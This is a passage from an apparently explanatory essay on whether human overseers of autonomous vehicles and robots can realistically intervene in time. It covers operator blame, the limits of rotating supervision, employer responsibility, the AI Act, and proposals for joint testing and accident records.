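The Uber operator met all three conditions as long as her duty was to watch the road. If Uber had told her only to respond to alarms, she could not have fulfilled her duty. Whether the Austin agent deserves blame depends mostly on what the picture showed. The agents in the blackout could not have solved the problem by working more carefully, because the company had decided how many agents there were and which questions the cars would send them.

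A supervisor can also meet the formal requirements and still lack the time to intervene. Suppose she checks 20 robots in turn for three seconds each, so that she returns to each robot once a minute. If a hazard is visible for five seconds before an accident, the chance that she looks at the robot at any point during those five seconds is only (5 + 3)/60, or about 13%. Even then, she may have less than a second left to react. Without an alarm, she would miss about 87% of such hazards, even though she has a view of every robot and a stop button for each, as a rule might require. A robot that could detect the hazard well enough to raise an alarm could usually stop by itself.

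The employer chooses the staffing, the displays, the alarms and the operator's powers, so it controls most of these conditions and should carry most of the responsibility when they are inadequate. The AI Act partly reflects this, since it requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It does not specify how many seconds an overseer needs or how many systems she may watch, and no single figure would suit both a hiring program and a surgical robot.

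A regulator could instead require companies to test the machine and the person together. For each type of failure that a person is supposed to catch, the company would measure how long people, including the slowest, take to notice it, decide what to do and act, and compare those times with the time available. If most people take too long, the company would have to change the machine or stop counting the person as a safeguard.

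Courts would also need records of each accident. California's new law requires companies to record how quickly their technicians respond and how they handle requests from emergency crews. It does not explicitly require them to record how long a remote assistant took to answer a car's request, how many other cars were waiting, or what picture she saw. An assistant accused of a careless answer would need those records to defend herself, and her employer would hold them.
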